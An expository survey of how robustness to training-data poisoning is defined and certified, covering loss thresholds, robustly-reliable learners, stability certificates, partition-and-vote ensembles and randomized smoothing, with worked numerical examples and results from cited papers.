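The worst-case loss, plotted against the attacker's budget, forms a curve, and a threshold determines a point on it. The invented numbers below describe a learner with 1,000 training examples and an untargeted attacker.

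| Examples the attacker may change | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 30 | 9% |
| 40 | 16% |
| 50 | 28% |

The curve never falls, because an attacker with a larger budget can do everything a smaller budget allows. A fixed τ is a horizontal line across the curve. At τ = 15%, this learner tolerates 30 changes but not 40, and at τ = 8% it tolerates 20 but not 30.

Curves of this kind are hard to compute. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) reports one for a linear classifier with nine features, trained on 100 points from an artificial dataset. The program found the exact worst case for up to five label flips. From six flips on, it reached its one-hour time limit and gave only an upper bound on the damage.

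A fixed threshold suits a user who knows how much error is acceptable in an application. But it lets a very accurate learner get much worse before the attack counts as a success, and it rules out every learner whose clean loss is above the threshold, even one that poison hardly affects. Measurements by Suya and colleagues show both effects. They ran the strongest known untargeted attacks on linear support vector machines, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean training set. The table applies three limits to four of their datasets.

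| Dataset | Clean error | Error after attack | Error below 20%? | Rise below 5 points? | Rise no more than 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 6s and 9s | 0.3% | 3.0% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Census records (Adult) | 21.5% | 24.7% | No | Yes | No |
| Photos of dogs and fish (Dogfish) | 0.8% | 8.7% | Yes | No | No |
| Filtered Enron emails | 0.2% | 33.3% | No | No | No |

Each "no" is conclusive, but a "yes" covers only the attacks that Suya and colleagues ran. The census classifier's error exceeds the fixed limit even before any attack, though poisoning adds little to it. The dog-and-fish classifier stays within the same limit even though poisoning raises its error to more than ten times its original value.

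#### Limits relative to clean loss

Subtracting the clean loss separates the harm done by poison from the difficulty of the problem, but the result depends on which clean loss is the baseline. A learner that ignores its data and always predicts 0 never gets worse under attack. If the baseline is its own clean loss, this useless learner tolerates every budget. Gao and colleagues avoid this in the agnostic setting by using the lowest clean loss in the hypothesis class as the baseline. They require the targeted risk to be within ε of this baseline with high probability over the training set. Chornomaz and colleagues use the same baseline but average over training sets, and call the difference the excess error.

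Gao and colleagues considered comparing a learner under attack with the best risk that any learner achieves under attack, which may seem fairer than comparing it with a hypothesis that faces no attack. They found this criterion arguably unnatural because the other learner may depend on the distribution. That learner can ignore the training data and always return the best hypothesis for the distribution, so poisoning has no effect on it. Matching the best learner under attack is therefore no easier than matching the best hypothesis on clean data.

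Chornomaz and colleagues also relate loss under attack to how much an attacker can change the predictions. For a deterministic learner and the 0-1 loss, let c be the average clean error and s the probability that some allowed attack changes the prediction on a random test input. The error under targeted attack is at least the larger of c and s, and at most c + s. If the clean error is 4% and an attacker can change 6% of the predictions, the error under attack is between 6% and 10%, depending on how many of the changeable predictions were already wrong.

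One can limit the ratio of the two losses instead of their difference. Suya and colleagues measure the difference but say the ratio may matter more in security-critical applications. The attack raised the error by nearly the same number of percentage points on the handwritten digits and the census records, but it multiplied the error by ten on the digits and by only about 1.15 on the census records.

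#### Limits that rise with the budget

Some definitions allow more loss when the attacker can do more. Suya and colleagues count an attack as effective if the rise in error exceeds the share of poison, a comparison shown in the last column of the table. By this rule the census classifier fails narrowly, with a rise of 3.2 points against 3% of poison, though they still group it with the robust datasets. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the best achievable excess error in the agnostic setting is about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension and η is the attacker's share of the data. A loss limit of this form doubles when η quadruples.

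Rising limits describe gradual deterioration well, but a single robustness number can't summarize whether a learner meets them. Suppose the error of the learner with the invented curve may be at most its clean error plus the share of changed examples. At 10 changes the limit is 5%, which the learner meets. At 20 the limit is 6% and its error is 7%, so it fails. If the curve then stayed flat at 7%, the learner would meet the limit again at 30 changes. With a fixed τ, failure at one budget implies failure at every larger budget, but a rising limit has to be checked separately at each budget.

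#### Sets of safe outputs

Because some errors matter more than others, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues let the user specify a set of safe outputs for each test example. They count an attack as successful on that example if the model's output falls outside the set. In their driving example, the model can safely mistake a lane marking for a person, but not a person for a lane marking.

A safe set can replace a loss and a threshold. It is equivalent to a loss that is 0 inside the set and 1 outside, with τ = 1. Conversely, any loss and threshold define a safe set, which contains the outputs whose loss is below τ. For log loss with τ = ln 2, these are the outputs that give the correct label a probability above one half. A safe set makes the user's priorities explicit, but it treats everything outside the set as equally bad, and it is hard to specify for generated text, where a question may have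 many acceptable answers.

#### Limits on the probability of failure

If a learner keeps its random bits private, its expected 0-1 loss on a test example is the probability of a wrong prediction, so thresholds between 0 and 1 are meaningful even for a single example. At τ = 0.05, that probability must be below 5%. The learner that tosses a coin to choose between two halves of its data has an expected loss of 1/2 against ten label flips, so it fails at this threshold but passes at τ = 1.

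The training set is also drawn at random, so the PAC definition under attack lets the learner miss its target on a share δ of clean training sets. If the attacker acts after the draw, that share must include every clean set that the attacker can corrupt enough to make the learner miss.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, consider an attacker who can choose any bad property of the trained model, such as an error above ε or a mistake on one particular input. If training on m clean examples produces this property with a small but non-negligible probability (at least one over some polynomial in m), the attacker can raise that probability to nearly 1 by replacing about √m of the examples, up to logarithmic factors, with other correctly labelled ones.

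The number of examples with a given feature typically varies by an amount on the order of √m between random samples of m examples. Imagine a learner that returns a good model function if more than half of its 10,000 training emails contain a link, and a bad one otherwise. If 51% of all mail contains a link, the number of emails with links in a sample averages 5,100, with a standard deviation of 50. The learner fails on about 2% of clean samples. An attacker who swaps 200 emails with links for correctly labelled emails without links makes it fail on about 98%. A small failure probability on clean data is therefore weak evidence of tolerance, unless failures are extremely rare or the attacker's budget is well below √m.

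### What a loss can hide

Proofs often bound the hinge loss because training minimises it, while users mostly care about wrong predictions, which the 0-1 loss counts. An upper bound on the hinge loss also bounds the 0-1 loss. When the score s has the wrong sign for the label y, y·s is at most 0, so the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·s) is at least 1. The hinge loss is therefore never smaller than the 0-1 loss, and an average hinge loss below 0.1 implies an error rate below 10%.

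The guarantee may be very loose, however. Suya and colleagues derived a bound on untargeted attacks in which the attacker adds a share ε of poison to the training data of a linear classifier. The argument has four steps:

1. The poisoned model's error on clean data is at most its hinge loss on clean data.
2. Since losses are never negative, that is at most its total training loss, which is the clean loss plus ε times the loss on the poison.
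3. Training minimises the total, so it is at most the total for the model trained on clean data alone.
4. The clean model's loss on a poisoned example is at most 1 plus the range of scores that it gives to permitted examples.

Together these steps give

error after poisoning ≤ clean hinge loss + ε × (1 + range of scores).

If the clean loss were 0.05, the poison fraction 3% and the range 10, the bound would be 0.05 + 0.03 × 11 = 0.38. If permitted examples could lie ten times further out, making the range 100, the bound would be 3.08, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

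The hinge-loss bound suggests that removing extreme examples should help. Suya and colleagues tried a filter that does this on the unfiltered Enron emails. The range of scores shrank roughly tenfold relative to the distance between the two classes. But the attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with a rise from 2.9% to 34.8% without the filter. The filter helped, but much less than the bound suggested.

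Unbounded losses can make a guarantee impossible. Suppose a learner predicts a house price as the mean of 100 training prices, and the loss is the squared error. An attacker who may set one price to any number can move the mean anywhere, and so can raise the loss to any threshold τ. The choice of learner also matters, because a median would stay within the range of the clean prices until the attacker controlled half of the training prices.

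Sosnin, Müller and colleagues handle this problem for attackers who can insert anything by clipping each example's contribution to each training step, which changes the learner. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues instead require poisoned examples to lie within a bounded region, which narrows the attack class. This restriction is reasonable for data such as physical measurements with known limits, and it excludes no workable attacks if the user would reject values outside those limits anyway.

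Log loss has no upper limit either. The learner that outputs the share of 1s gives the correct label a probability of 0 after 70 flips, so its loss is infinite. Even if this happened on only one test input in a million, the average loss would be infinite. A learner that never outputs a probability below 0.01 avoids this problem because its log loss cannot exceed about 4.6.

Averages of bounded losses have the opposite weakness, because they can stay low even when a model fails completely on rare inputs. Suppose mail from one small bank makes up one message in a thousand, and a poisoned spam filter blocks all of it. The filter's error rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little to cross any of the thresholds above. To protect the bank's customers, a definition needs a separate threshold for that mail or a targeted loss on each message. The objectives that Sosnin, Müller and colleagues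 use allow a separate threshold, since they average over whatever test set the user supplies, which could consist only of the bank's messages.

### Recent definitions with and without a threshold

Work from 2025 and 2026 also quantifies over every attacker within the limits, but τ seldom appears in it as a free parameter.

| Definition | Year | What the attacker faces | Quantity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
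| Gao and colleagues | 2021 | A learner with fixed random bits | Worst loss on a test example | Any τ |
| Gupta and colleagues | 2025 | Any hypothesis in the class that fits the data | Fewest label flips that succeed | The label the attacker wants |
| Chornomaz and colleagues | 2025 | A learner with private or public random bits | Excess error under attack | None |
| Bose and colleagues | 2025 | A learner that updates after each example | Long-run average loss | None |
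| Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues | 2026 | A training function with a fixed random seed | Largest value of a chosen objective | None |

The 2026 definition is the closest in form to that of Gao and colleagues. It takes a training function M, which includes the starting weights, the order of the data and all other settings. It also takes a set T(S) of allowed datasets and an objective J that measures the attacker's success. The worst case is

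max over S' in T(S) of J(M(S')).

If J is the loss on one test example, this is the targeted poisoning loss, with one exception. The attacker cannot reorder the data, because each poisoned example keeps the place of the one it replaces. Both definitions fix the learner's random bits, so a result holds for only one seed.

When the worst-case error is known exactly, leaving out τ lets the user compare that error with any threshold later. An upper bound settles the comparison for only some thresholds. If the worst-case error is known only to be at most 30%, the learner tolerates the attack at τ = 35%, but may or may not tolerate it at τ = 20%.

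The objective J can also describe harm that no loss on the final model captures. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues computed a worst-case attack on a linear regression trained on 320 examples to predict diabetes progression. The attacker could alter 50 labels by up to 0.5 each and tried to maximise the average training loss over the whole of training. The worst-case attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling. This objective depends on every intermediate model, whereas f(S', x) is the output of the final model.

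## Predictions that cannot be changed and predictions that are correct

The robustness of a test example depends on its correct label, which a deployed learner does not know. But a learner can often work out how hard its prediction is to change. For each input, Gao and colleagues' certifying learner outputs a predicted label y and a number b such that no attack with a budget below b changes the prediction. Given 70 training labels of 1 and 30 of 0, a learner that predicts the majority label outputs (1, 20), whether or not 1 is correct.

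### Valid on one training set, on most or on all

A learner's certificates may be valid on some training sets and false on others. For example, a version of the majority learner could attach the number 10 to every prediction. With 70 1s and 30 0s, this certificate is valid but understates the true value. With 55 1s and 45 0s, it is false, because five flips produce a tie and the learner predicts 0 on ties. If each label is 1 with a probability of 70%, about 99% of clean training sets contain at least 60 1s, which makes the certificate valid. The version that counts the labels gives valid certificates on every training set, and Gao and colleagues call such a learner universal. Their basic definition of learnability with certificates is weaker, since it allows the certificates to be false on a share δ of clean training sets.

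Certified correctness at budget b is the probability that, on a fresh test example, the predicted label is right and its certificate is at least b. Suppose a learner is right on nine of ten equally likely inputs and attaches a certificate of at least 5 to seven of those nine. Its certified correctness at budget 5 is 70%, even if its one wrong prediction also has a certificate of 5. Researchers who build practical defences report this quantity on a test set, and *Run-Off Election* (2023) calls it the certified fraction.

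### A learner that ignores its data

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) object in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* that a prediction can be impossible to change and still be worthless. For example, a learner that ignores its data and labels every input negative counts as a certifying learner with unlimited certificates, yet it is wrong on every positive input.

Certified correctness partly addresses this objection because it counts only predictions that are also correct. For a spam filter that lets everything through, it equals the share of legitimate mail at every budget, so this useless filter still scores 90% when 90% of the mail is legitimate. Learnability with certificates excludes the filter because it requires a score of at least 1 − ε on every realizable distribution, and the filter scores 0 on a distribution that contains only spam.

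Certified correctness does not help someone who receives a single prediction, because it is an average and computing it takes test examples with known labels. Gao and colleagues require a certificate to hold whether the prediction is right or wrong. They considered requiring it only for right predictions, but a learner usually can't tell which those are. Under that weaker rule, any learner with low error under attack could certify every prediction against the attacker's full budget.

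Sensible learners can also be stable and wrong. Suppose the training set contains 50 copies of the input 1, all labelled 0, and 50 copies of the input 10, all labelled 1. The fewest-errors learner, which tries each training input as a cut-off, returns 10 and so predicts 0 for the input 6. An attacker who can only flip labels needs at least 25 flips to change that prediction. But if the true cut-off is 5, the prediction is wrong, and the learner cannot tell because cut-offs of 5 and 10 fit the data equally well. Certificates of stability are still in use. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) certifies, with high probability, that a model trained on poisoned images gives a test image the same label as a model trained on the clean ones, but that label may be wrong.

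### Robustly-reliable learners

Balcan and colleagues instead define a learner whose guarantee concerns the correct label. A robustly-reliable learner outputs a label y and a level η for each input. The label must be correct whenever two conditions hold:

- The target function, which labelled the clean data, belongs to the hypothesis class.
- The attacker corrupted at most a share η of the training examples.

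A negative level means that the learner abstains. The learner that always predicts negative can't give its predictions a level of 0 or more unless every function in the class is negative on every input. Unlike the certificates of Gao and colleagues, a level includes its endpoint, so a level equivalent to 19 examples covers 19 corruptions.

If the attacker corrupted at most b examples, the target makes at most b errors on the received set S', because it labels all the untouched examples correctly. The learner therefore considers every hypothesis with at most b errors on S' as a possible target. The agreement region of these hypotheses is the set of inputs on which they all give the same label, and that label must be correct because the target is one of them. If two of them disagree about an input x, either could be the target, since correcting its errors on S' gives a clean training set that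 the attacker could have turned into S'. A learner that commits to one label for x at this level of corruption would be wrong in one of the two cases.

#### An example with twenty training inputs

Suppose a learner again fits cut-off rules, with training inputs 1 to 20 and a true cut-off of 11. The clean labels are then 0 for 1 to 10 and 1 for 11 to 20. To classify 14.5, the learner finds the fewest training errors made by any rule that predicts 1 there, and the fewest made by any rule that predicts 0. The cut-off 11 predicts 1 and makes no errors. The best rule that predicts 0 has its cut-off at 15 and errs on 11, 12, 13 and 14. If at most three examples are corrupted, every possible target predicts 1, so the learner outputs 1 with a level of 3 examples, or 15%. An attacker who flips the labels of 12 and 13 reduces that level.

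| Training set | Test input | Fewest errors if the prediction is 0 | Fewest errors if it is 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.5 | 0 | 0 | Abstains |
| Clean | 14.5 | 4 | 0 | 1, correct with up to 3 corruptions |
| Clean | 17.5 | 7 | 0 | 1, correct with up to 6 corruptions |
| 12 and 13 flipped | 14.5 | 2 | 1 | 1, correct with up to 1 corruption |
| 12 and 13 flipped | 17.5 | 5 | 1 | 1, correct with up to 4 corruptions |

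Balcan and colleagues proved that any training procedure that finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors can compute these numbers. Adding 21 copies of the input 14.5 with label 0 forces the procedure to predict 0 there, because a rule that predicts 1 makes at least 21 errors, while a rule that predicts 0 makes at most 20, one for each original example. Labeling the copies 1 instead forces the prediction 1. The level is the larger of the two resulting error counts, minus one.

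#### Matching bounds

The table shows that an attacker can lower the level at a chosen input. An input x keeps a level of at least b under every attack with budget b exactly when k is greater than 2b, where k is the smallest number of clean training examples on which a hypothesis that mislabels x differs from the target. For the input 14.5, k is 4.

If k is greater than 2b, a hypothesis that mislabels x makes at least k errors on the clean set. The attacker can remove at most b of these errors, so more than b remain and the learner rules the hypothesis out. If k is at most 2b, the attacker can flip the labels of about half of the k examples. In the table, flipping the labels of 12 and 13 produces a set that is two flips from the clean data for both cut-off 11 and cut-off 15. These cut-offs label 14.5 differently, so no robustly-reliable learner can give that input a level of 2. The upper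 and lower bounds match, so no other robustly-reliable learner has a larger safe region.

As the random sample grows, k/m approaches the share of the population on which the two hypotheses differ. The only hypotheses that matter then are those that differ from the target on a share of about 2η or less. For cut-off rules, these hypotheses leave the correct prediction in doubt for a share of about 2η of the inputs on each side of the true cut-off, or about 4η in total.

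### Certificates computed on poisoned data

The defender holds the received set S' and may never see the clean set S. A certificate computed on S' covers further changes to S', whereas the defender is worried about the changes that already turned S into S'. The certificate is still useful because most attack classes are symmetric. If the attacker turned S into S' with b flips, then b flips can also turn S' back into S. So if no set of b flips to S' can change a prediction, the same learner would have made that prediction on S.

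This argument needs certificates that are valid on S' itself. Validity on most clean training sets isn't enough, because S' is not a random draw and the attacker may have made it one of the exceptions. Suppose the defender uses the lazy majority learner and receives 51 1s and 49 0s. The learner's certificate of 10 would imply that no attack with fewer than ten flips produced the prediction 1. But the clean set may have contained 50 1s and 50 0s, in which case a single flip produced that prediction.

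When the attacker can only add examples, the defender has to consider removals from the received data rather than further additions. For example, the leftmost learner uses the smallest training input labelled 1 as its cut-off. Suppose the received inputs are 1 to 10, with label 1 from 6 upwards. The learner predicts 1 for the input 7, and further additions cannot change that because they can only lower the cut-off, so a certificate against additions would be unlimited. Yet the attacker may have added the examples at 6 and 7, and without them the cut-off would be 8 and the prediction 0. For the input 3, one addition could change the prediction of 0, but no removal could, so the learner would have predicted 0 from the clean data however many examples the attacker added.

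Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, build this reasoning into their definition. They assume the attacker contributed up to n examples, and they consider every set obtained by deleting up to n examples from the received set. With 13 examples and n = 2, there are 92 such sets, including the received set. For one image of a handwritten 7, their tool proved in 90 seconds that the prediction stays the same for n = 192, which covers about 10^432 sets. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, derive their certificates from a vote among classifiers. They avoid the problem of direction by using the symmetric distance, which is the same in both directions.

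If the attack stayed within the stated budget, the definitions allow different conclusions from the received set:

- A valid stability certificate shows that the learner would have predicted the same label from clean data. That label may be wrong.
- A certified correctness of 70% shows that the learner would have been right on at least 70% of test examples after training on clean data. Estimating this figure requires test labels that the attacker could not touch.
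- A robustly-reliable prediction is correct, provided the target belongs to the class.

A robustly-reliable prediction from the agreement region is also stable, in that every learner that fits the clean data perfectly would have made the same prediction from that data. Any hypothesis with no errors on the clean data makes at most b errors on S', so it gives the shared label.

### When the target lies outside the class

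The guarantee of correctness can fail if the assumption about the target is false. In the example with twenty inputs, suppose the correct label of 17.5 is 0, a rare exception that does not appear in the training examples. No cut-off rule can represent this exception. The learner predicts 1 with a level of six examples and is wrong, even though nobody has altered the data.

Balcan and colleagues also give an agnostic version, in which the user supplies a number ν and the output label must match that of every hypothesis whose error on the clean set is at most ν. The learner now checks for agreement among all hypotheses with an error of at most η + ν on the received set. With ν = 5%, or one error in twenty, the level at 14.5 on the clean data falls from 3 to 2. This version can give a wrong label even when the attacker stays within budget, but only where every hypothesis with an error of at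 most ν on the clean set is wrong too. It would still misclassify 17.5, because the cut-off 11 makes no errors on the clean set and also predicts 1. Correct labels cannot be guaranteed in general here. Chornomaz and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, in the agnostic setting, a small budget can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 1.

A larger hypothesis class is more likely to contain the target, but it also contains more hypotheses that disagree. If two hypotheses in the class fit the whole training set and give x different labels, a robustly-reliable learner must abstain on x. In *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, Blum and Saless (2024) point out that this makes the definition vacuous for very flexible classes. They replace membership in the class with a limit on the target's complexity. Their learner receives a budget b and outputs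 a label with a complexity bound. The label is correct if the attacker added at most b examples and the target is less complex than the bound.

In one of their examples, the inputs lie on a line and a function's complexity is the number of times its label changes from left to right. A function needs at least seven changes to fit the training data without errors. The learner's output for one test point depends on the budget as follows.

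| Examples the attacker may have added | Predicted label | Correct if the target changes label fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | + | 9 times |
| 1 | + | 7 times |
| 2 | + | 5 times |
| 3 | + | 4 times |
| 4 | + | 3 times |
| 5 | + | 2 times |
| 6 | Abstains | |
| 7 or 8 | − | 1 time |

A user who wants a guarantee against more poison must therefore assume a simpler target. At a budget of 7, the prediction becomes negative, but the guarantee holds only if the target never changes label. The definition does not specify a reasonable limit on complexity, and a user who sets the limit too low can receive a wrong label along with a guarantee.

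### What abstaining costs

For cut-off rules on large samples, a learner that guards against 1% poisoning cannot guarantee its predictions on about 4% of inputs. That share rises with the dimension of the problem. For linear classifiers in nine dimensions, with inputs spread evenly over a ball, Balcan and colleagues calculate that their learner can guarantee its predictions on more than 80% of inputs at the same level of poisoning. Their bound on the share of inputs without a guarantee grows with the square root of the dimension, so it ensures guaranteed predictions on only about a third of inputs in 100 dimensions and on none in 250.

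An attacker can also try to make the learner abstain. An attack within the budget cannot cause a confident mistake, but it may cause the learner to withhold an answer on an input the attacker chooses. If an abstention sends a loan application to a human reviewer, an attacker could delay a rival's application this way.

The defender can estimate from the received set how many inputs are safe from this. Balcan and colleagues proved that an input keeps its level under every attack with budget b if all hypotheses with at most 3b errors on S' agree about it. In the example with 12 and 13 flipped and b = 2, this test confirms that the inputs up to 6 and from 19 upwards are safe. The test is cautious, since the inputs from 15 to 18 are also safe.

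Collecting more data helps only if the attacker's budget does not grow with it. Suppose the attacker can change nine examples in all. For cut-off rules, an input is safe once 19 clean training inputs lie between it and the true cut-off. If 20% of the population falls in that gap, 95 examples will supply 19 of them on average, but if only 1% does, it takes 1,900. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025), in *Proofs as Explanations*, proved a general version for clean samples. Let p be the smallest share of the population on which a hypothesis that mislabels x differs from the target. The number of examples needed before the data can certify x is then on the order of

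(b + d·log(1/p) + log(1/δ)) / p,

where d is the VC dimension and δ the allowed probability of failure. Inputs near the boundary have a small p and need the most data.

Once the data can certify a prediction, a few training examples may be enough to prove it to someone else. With up to three corruptions, the examples at 11, 12, 13 and 14, all labelled 1, prove that the label at 14.5 is 1, because at least one of the four must be genuine and the true cut-off lies at or below it. With no corruption, d examples are always enough to prove a certified prediction for linear classifiers through the origin in d dimensions. But a low VC dimension does not ensure a short proof. The class of classifiers that label exactly one of n inputs positive has VC dimension 1, yet proving from the other inputs that a given input is positive requires showing that all n − 1 of them are negative.

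Robustly-reliable predictions can also take a lot of computation, since the general method retrains for every test input. Balcan and colleagues found a polynomial-time alternative for linear classifiers under malicious noise, where chance decides which examples the attacker controls. It works for a family of input distributions that includes the Gaussian. For functions on a line, Blum and Saless prepare tables during training and then answer each query in time proportional to b. Finding the best guarantee is NP-hard for three or more labels under another of their complexity measures, which is based on the distance between the data and the decision boundary. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) extends reliability guarantees to altered test inputs and to changes in the data distribution, but leaves open how to compute them efficiently for neural networks.

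## Guarantees from voting, added randomness and differential privacy

A defender can get guarantees for neural networks without analysing how the networks learn. One way is to let each training example influence only a few models and have the models vote. Another is to add randomness to training, so that a few changed examples cannot change the outcome much.

### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi take the voting approach in Deep Partition Aggregation, which works in three steps:

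1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of several parts.
2. A deterministic training procedure fits one model to each part, using no other labelled data.
3. Each model predicts a label for the test input, and the label with the most votes wins. A tie goes to the label that comes first in a fixed order.

The rule that assigns each example to a part must depend only on that example. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. An attacker can craft an image that lands in a chosen part, but cannot change which part any other image lands in. A rule based on position in the training list would be unsafe, because one example inserted at the front would shift all the others and could change every part. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples within each part and fix the random seeds, so that each model depends only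 on which examples its part contains.

One inserted or removed example therefore changes one part and at most one vote. The lead shrinks most, by two, when a model switches from the winner to the runner-up. If the winner has n₁ votes and a rival has n₂, the rival cannot overtake it after

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

insertions and removals, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and t is 0 if the winner would win a tie against this rival and 1 if it would lose one. The smallest of these numbers over all rivals is a budget that the prediction tolerates.

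Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3. Two switched votes produce a 5 to 5 tie, so the prediction tolerates two changes if ties go to the original winner and one otherwise. Even a unanimous vote certifies tolerance of at most five changes.

If an attacker replaces an example, the new one may go to a different part, so one replacement can switch two votes. The 7 to 3 vote tolerates one replacement if the leading class wins ties, and possibly none if it loses them. A label flip affects only one part if the rule ignores labels, as the pixel sum does.

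The certificate is sound for any deterministic training procedure because it uses only the votes. It is usually not exact, since it assumes that a single example can switch any model's vote.

### The first results on images

Levine and Feizi tested the method in 2020 on two standard image datasets, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits for training) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs in ten categories). The median certificate in the table is the largest number of changes for which at least half of all test images are both correctly classified and certified. These certificates cover targeted attacks.

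| Dataset | Changes allowed | Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Insertions and removals | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 |
| MNIST | Insertions and removals | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions and removals | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions and removals | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions and removals | 1,000 | 44.5% | 23.2% | None |
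| MNIST | Label flips | 3,000 | 93.9% | 57.7% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flips | 1,000 | 89.0% | 75.8% | 392 |

More parts raise the highest possible certificate but leave each model with less data. With 3,000 parts, each MNIST model trains on about 20 digits and is right only half the time, yet the vote is right on 93% of test images. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are harder to learn from so few examples. With 1,000 parts, the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images even without an attack, so no median certificate exists.

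The label-flip results are much better because the defender can trust the images. Levine and Feizi first trained a network on all the images without labels to extract features, and then gave each model only the labels from its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, this raised the median certificate from 9 insertions or removals to 392 label flips, and the accuracy from 70% to 89%.

An extreme case used only the digits 1 and 7, with 13,007 training images and one image per part. Levine and Feizi sorted the images into two clusters without using labels, so each training label amounted to one vote on which cluster contained the 7s. This learner was right on 95.5% of test images, and each of those predictions tolerated 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels. It is essentially the majority learner, and it does well because these two digits can be told apart almost without labels.

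### Getting more from the votes

Later methods give larger certificates with the same amount of data per model. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) split the data into smaller parts and give each part to several models. If each part goes to four models, there are four times as many models, and one poisoned example can change four votes.

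This helps because the four models may already disagree. Suppose three of them vote for the winner and one for the runner-up. Poisoning their shared part can then reduce the winner's lead by at most six votes, compared with eight if all four had voted for the winner. In the original method, an attacker can pick parts whose single model votes for the winner. Wang and colleagues' method raised the share of test images certified as correct by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on a set of traffic signs, but it requires training several times as many models.

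*Run-Off Election* instead uses the votes for labels that have no chance of winning. After a first vote, every model chooses between the top two labels according to its own scores. Suppose ten models cast five votes for cat, three for dog and two for bird, and ties go to cat. The ordinary vote tolerates one change. If the two bird models prefer cat to dog, cat wins the run-off by 7 to 3, and that lead tolerates two changes.

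The attacker also has new options, such as eliminating cat in the first round or replacing dog with an easier opponent, so the certificate must cover both rounds. In this example the certificate is still two, provided the dog models prefer cat to bird. Adding a run-off to the method of Wang and colleagues raised the certified share by up to another 4.7 points on CIFAR-10. A run-off added to the original partition method sometimes beat theirs with about one thirty-second of the training compute, though it can slightly lower accuracy on clean data.

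### Counting the flips that each model withstands

All these certificates assume that one poisoned example can switch a model's vote. That is often far too pessimistic when parts are large. A model trained on 5,000 photographs may not change its prediction until an attacker has flipped dozens of labels. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, replace the assumption with the true cost for each model. Their method, EnsembleCert, covers only label flips and has two steps:

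1. For each model and each label, compute the smallest number of flips in the model's part that would make it predict that label.
2. Find the cheapest combination of switched votes that changes the overall prediction. The certificate is one less than its cost.

In the earlier 7 to 3 vote, with two labels and ties going to the winner, the attacker must switch three votes. Suppose the seven models that voted for the winner need 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12 flips to switch. The attacker then needs at least 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 flips, so the prediction tolerates 14, compared with two under the old certificate.

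With more labels, the attacker has more choices. Moving a vote from the winner to the chosen rival reduces the lead by two. Moving it to a third label reduces the lead by only one but may require less poisoning. Choosing one option per model to minimize the total poisoning is a form of the knapsack problem, which is hard in general. Here, each option reduces the lead by at most two, so the problem can be solved in time that grows with the square of the number of models. The search only needs to check when a rival overtakes the original winner. If a third label ends up ahead of both, the attack has still changed the prediction, and a search with that label as the rival will find an attack that requires no more poisoning.

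In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the median certificate was 219 flips with ten parts, compared with 173 for the old method with 1,000 parts. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. These medians cover only correctly classified test images.

The gain depends on how strongly the models are regularised. These experiments used strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit individual labels. With weak regularisation, one or a few flips often switch a model's vote, so knowing the exact number needed adds little and more parts are better. Levine and Feizi certified a median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10, compared with 219 here, but they used different models, and their median covers all test images, including those the vote gets wrong. Mohgaonkar and colleagues showed that a large number of parts is not always necessary for strong certificates and can even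 weaken them.

The true costs are hard to compute. The main experiment used infinitely wide neural networks because their predictions follow a formula in the training labels that makes exact certificates for single networks possible. For networks of finite width, the results are approximate, and the error shrinks as the width grows. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried finite linear models with cruder bounds on the costs. EnsembleCert again improved on the old certificates, but the computation was feasible only for a small number of parts. Even with infinitely wide networks, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took from about 5 seconds with 50 parts to nearly two minutes with 500, whereas the old certificate only requires counting the votes.

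### Randomly flipped labels

The defender can also weaken the influence of each label by adding noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) starts from a learner for two labels and flips each training label independently with probability q before training. The smoothed learner predicts the label that the original learner is most likely to predict under this noise. Let p be the probability that the original learner predicts that label.

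Suppose an attacker changes r labels before the defender adds the noise. Any noisy set of labels could have come from either the clean or the attacked labels, and only its probability differs. A measure of this difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals r(1 − 2q)·ln((1 − q)/q). The most probable prediction cannot change as long as the divergence is at most −½·ln(4p(1 − p)). Solving for r gives the certificate:

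r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q)·ln((1 − q)/q)].

With q = 0.4, the prediction tolerates 19 flips if p = 0.99 and 34 if p = 0.999. With q = 0.1 and p = 0.99, it tolerates none. More noise therefore certifies more flips for a given p, but it also makes training less reliable, which tends to lower p.

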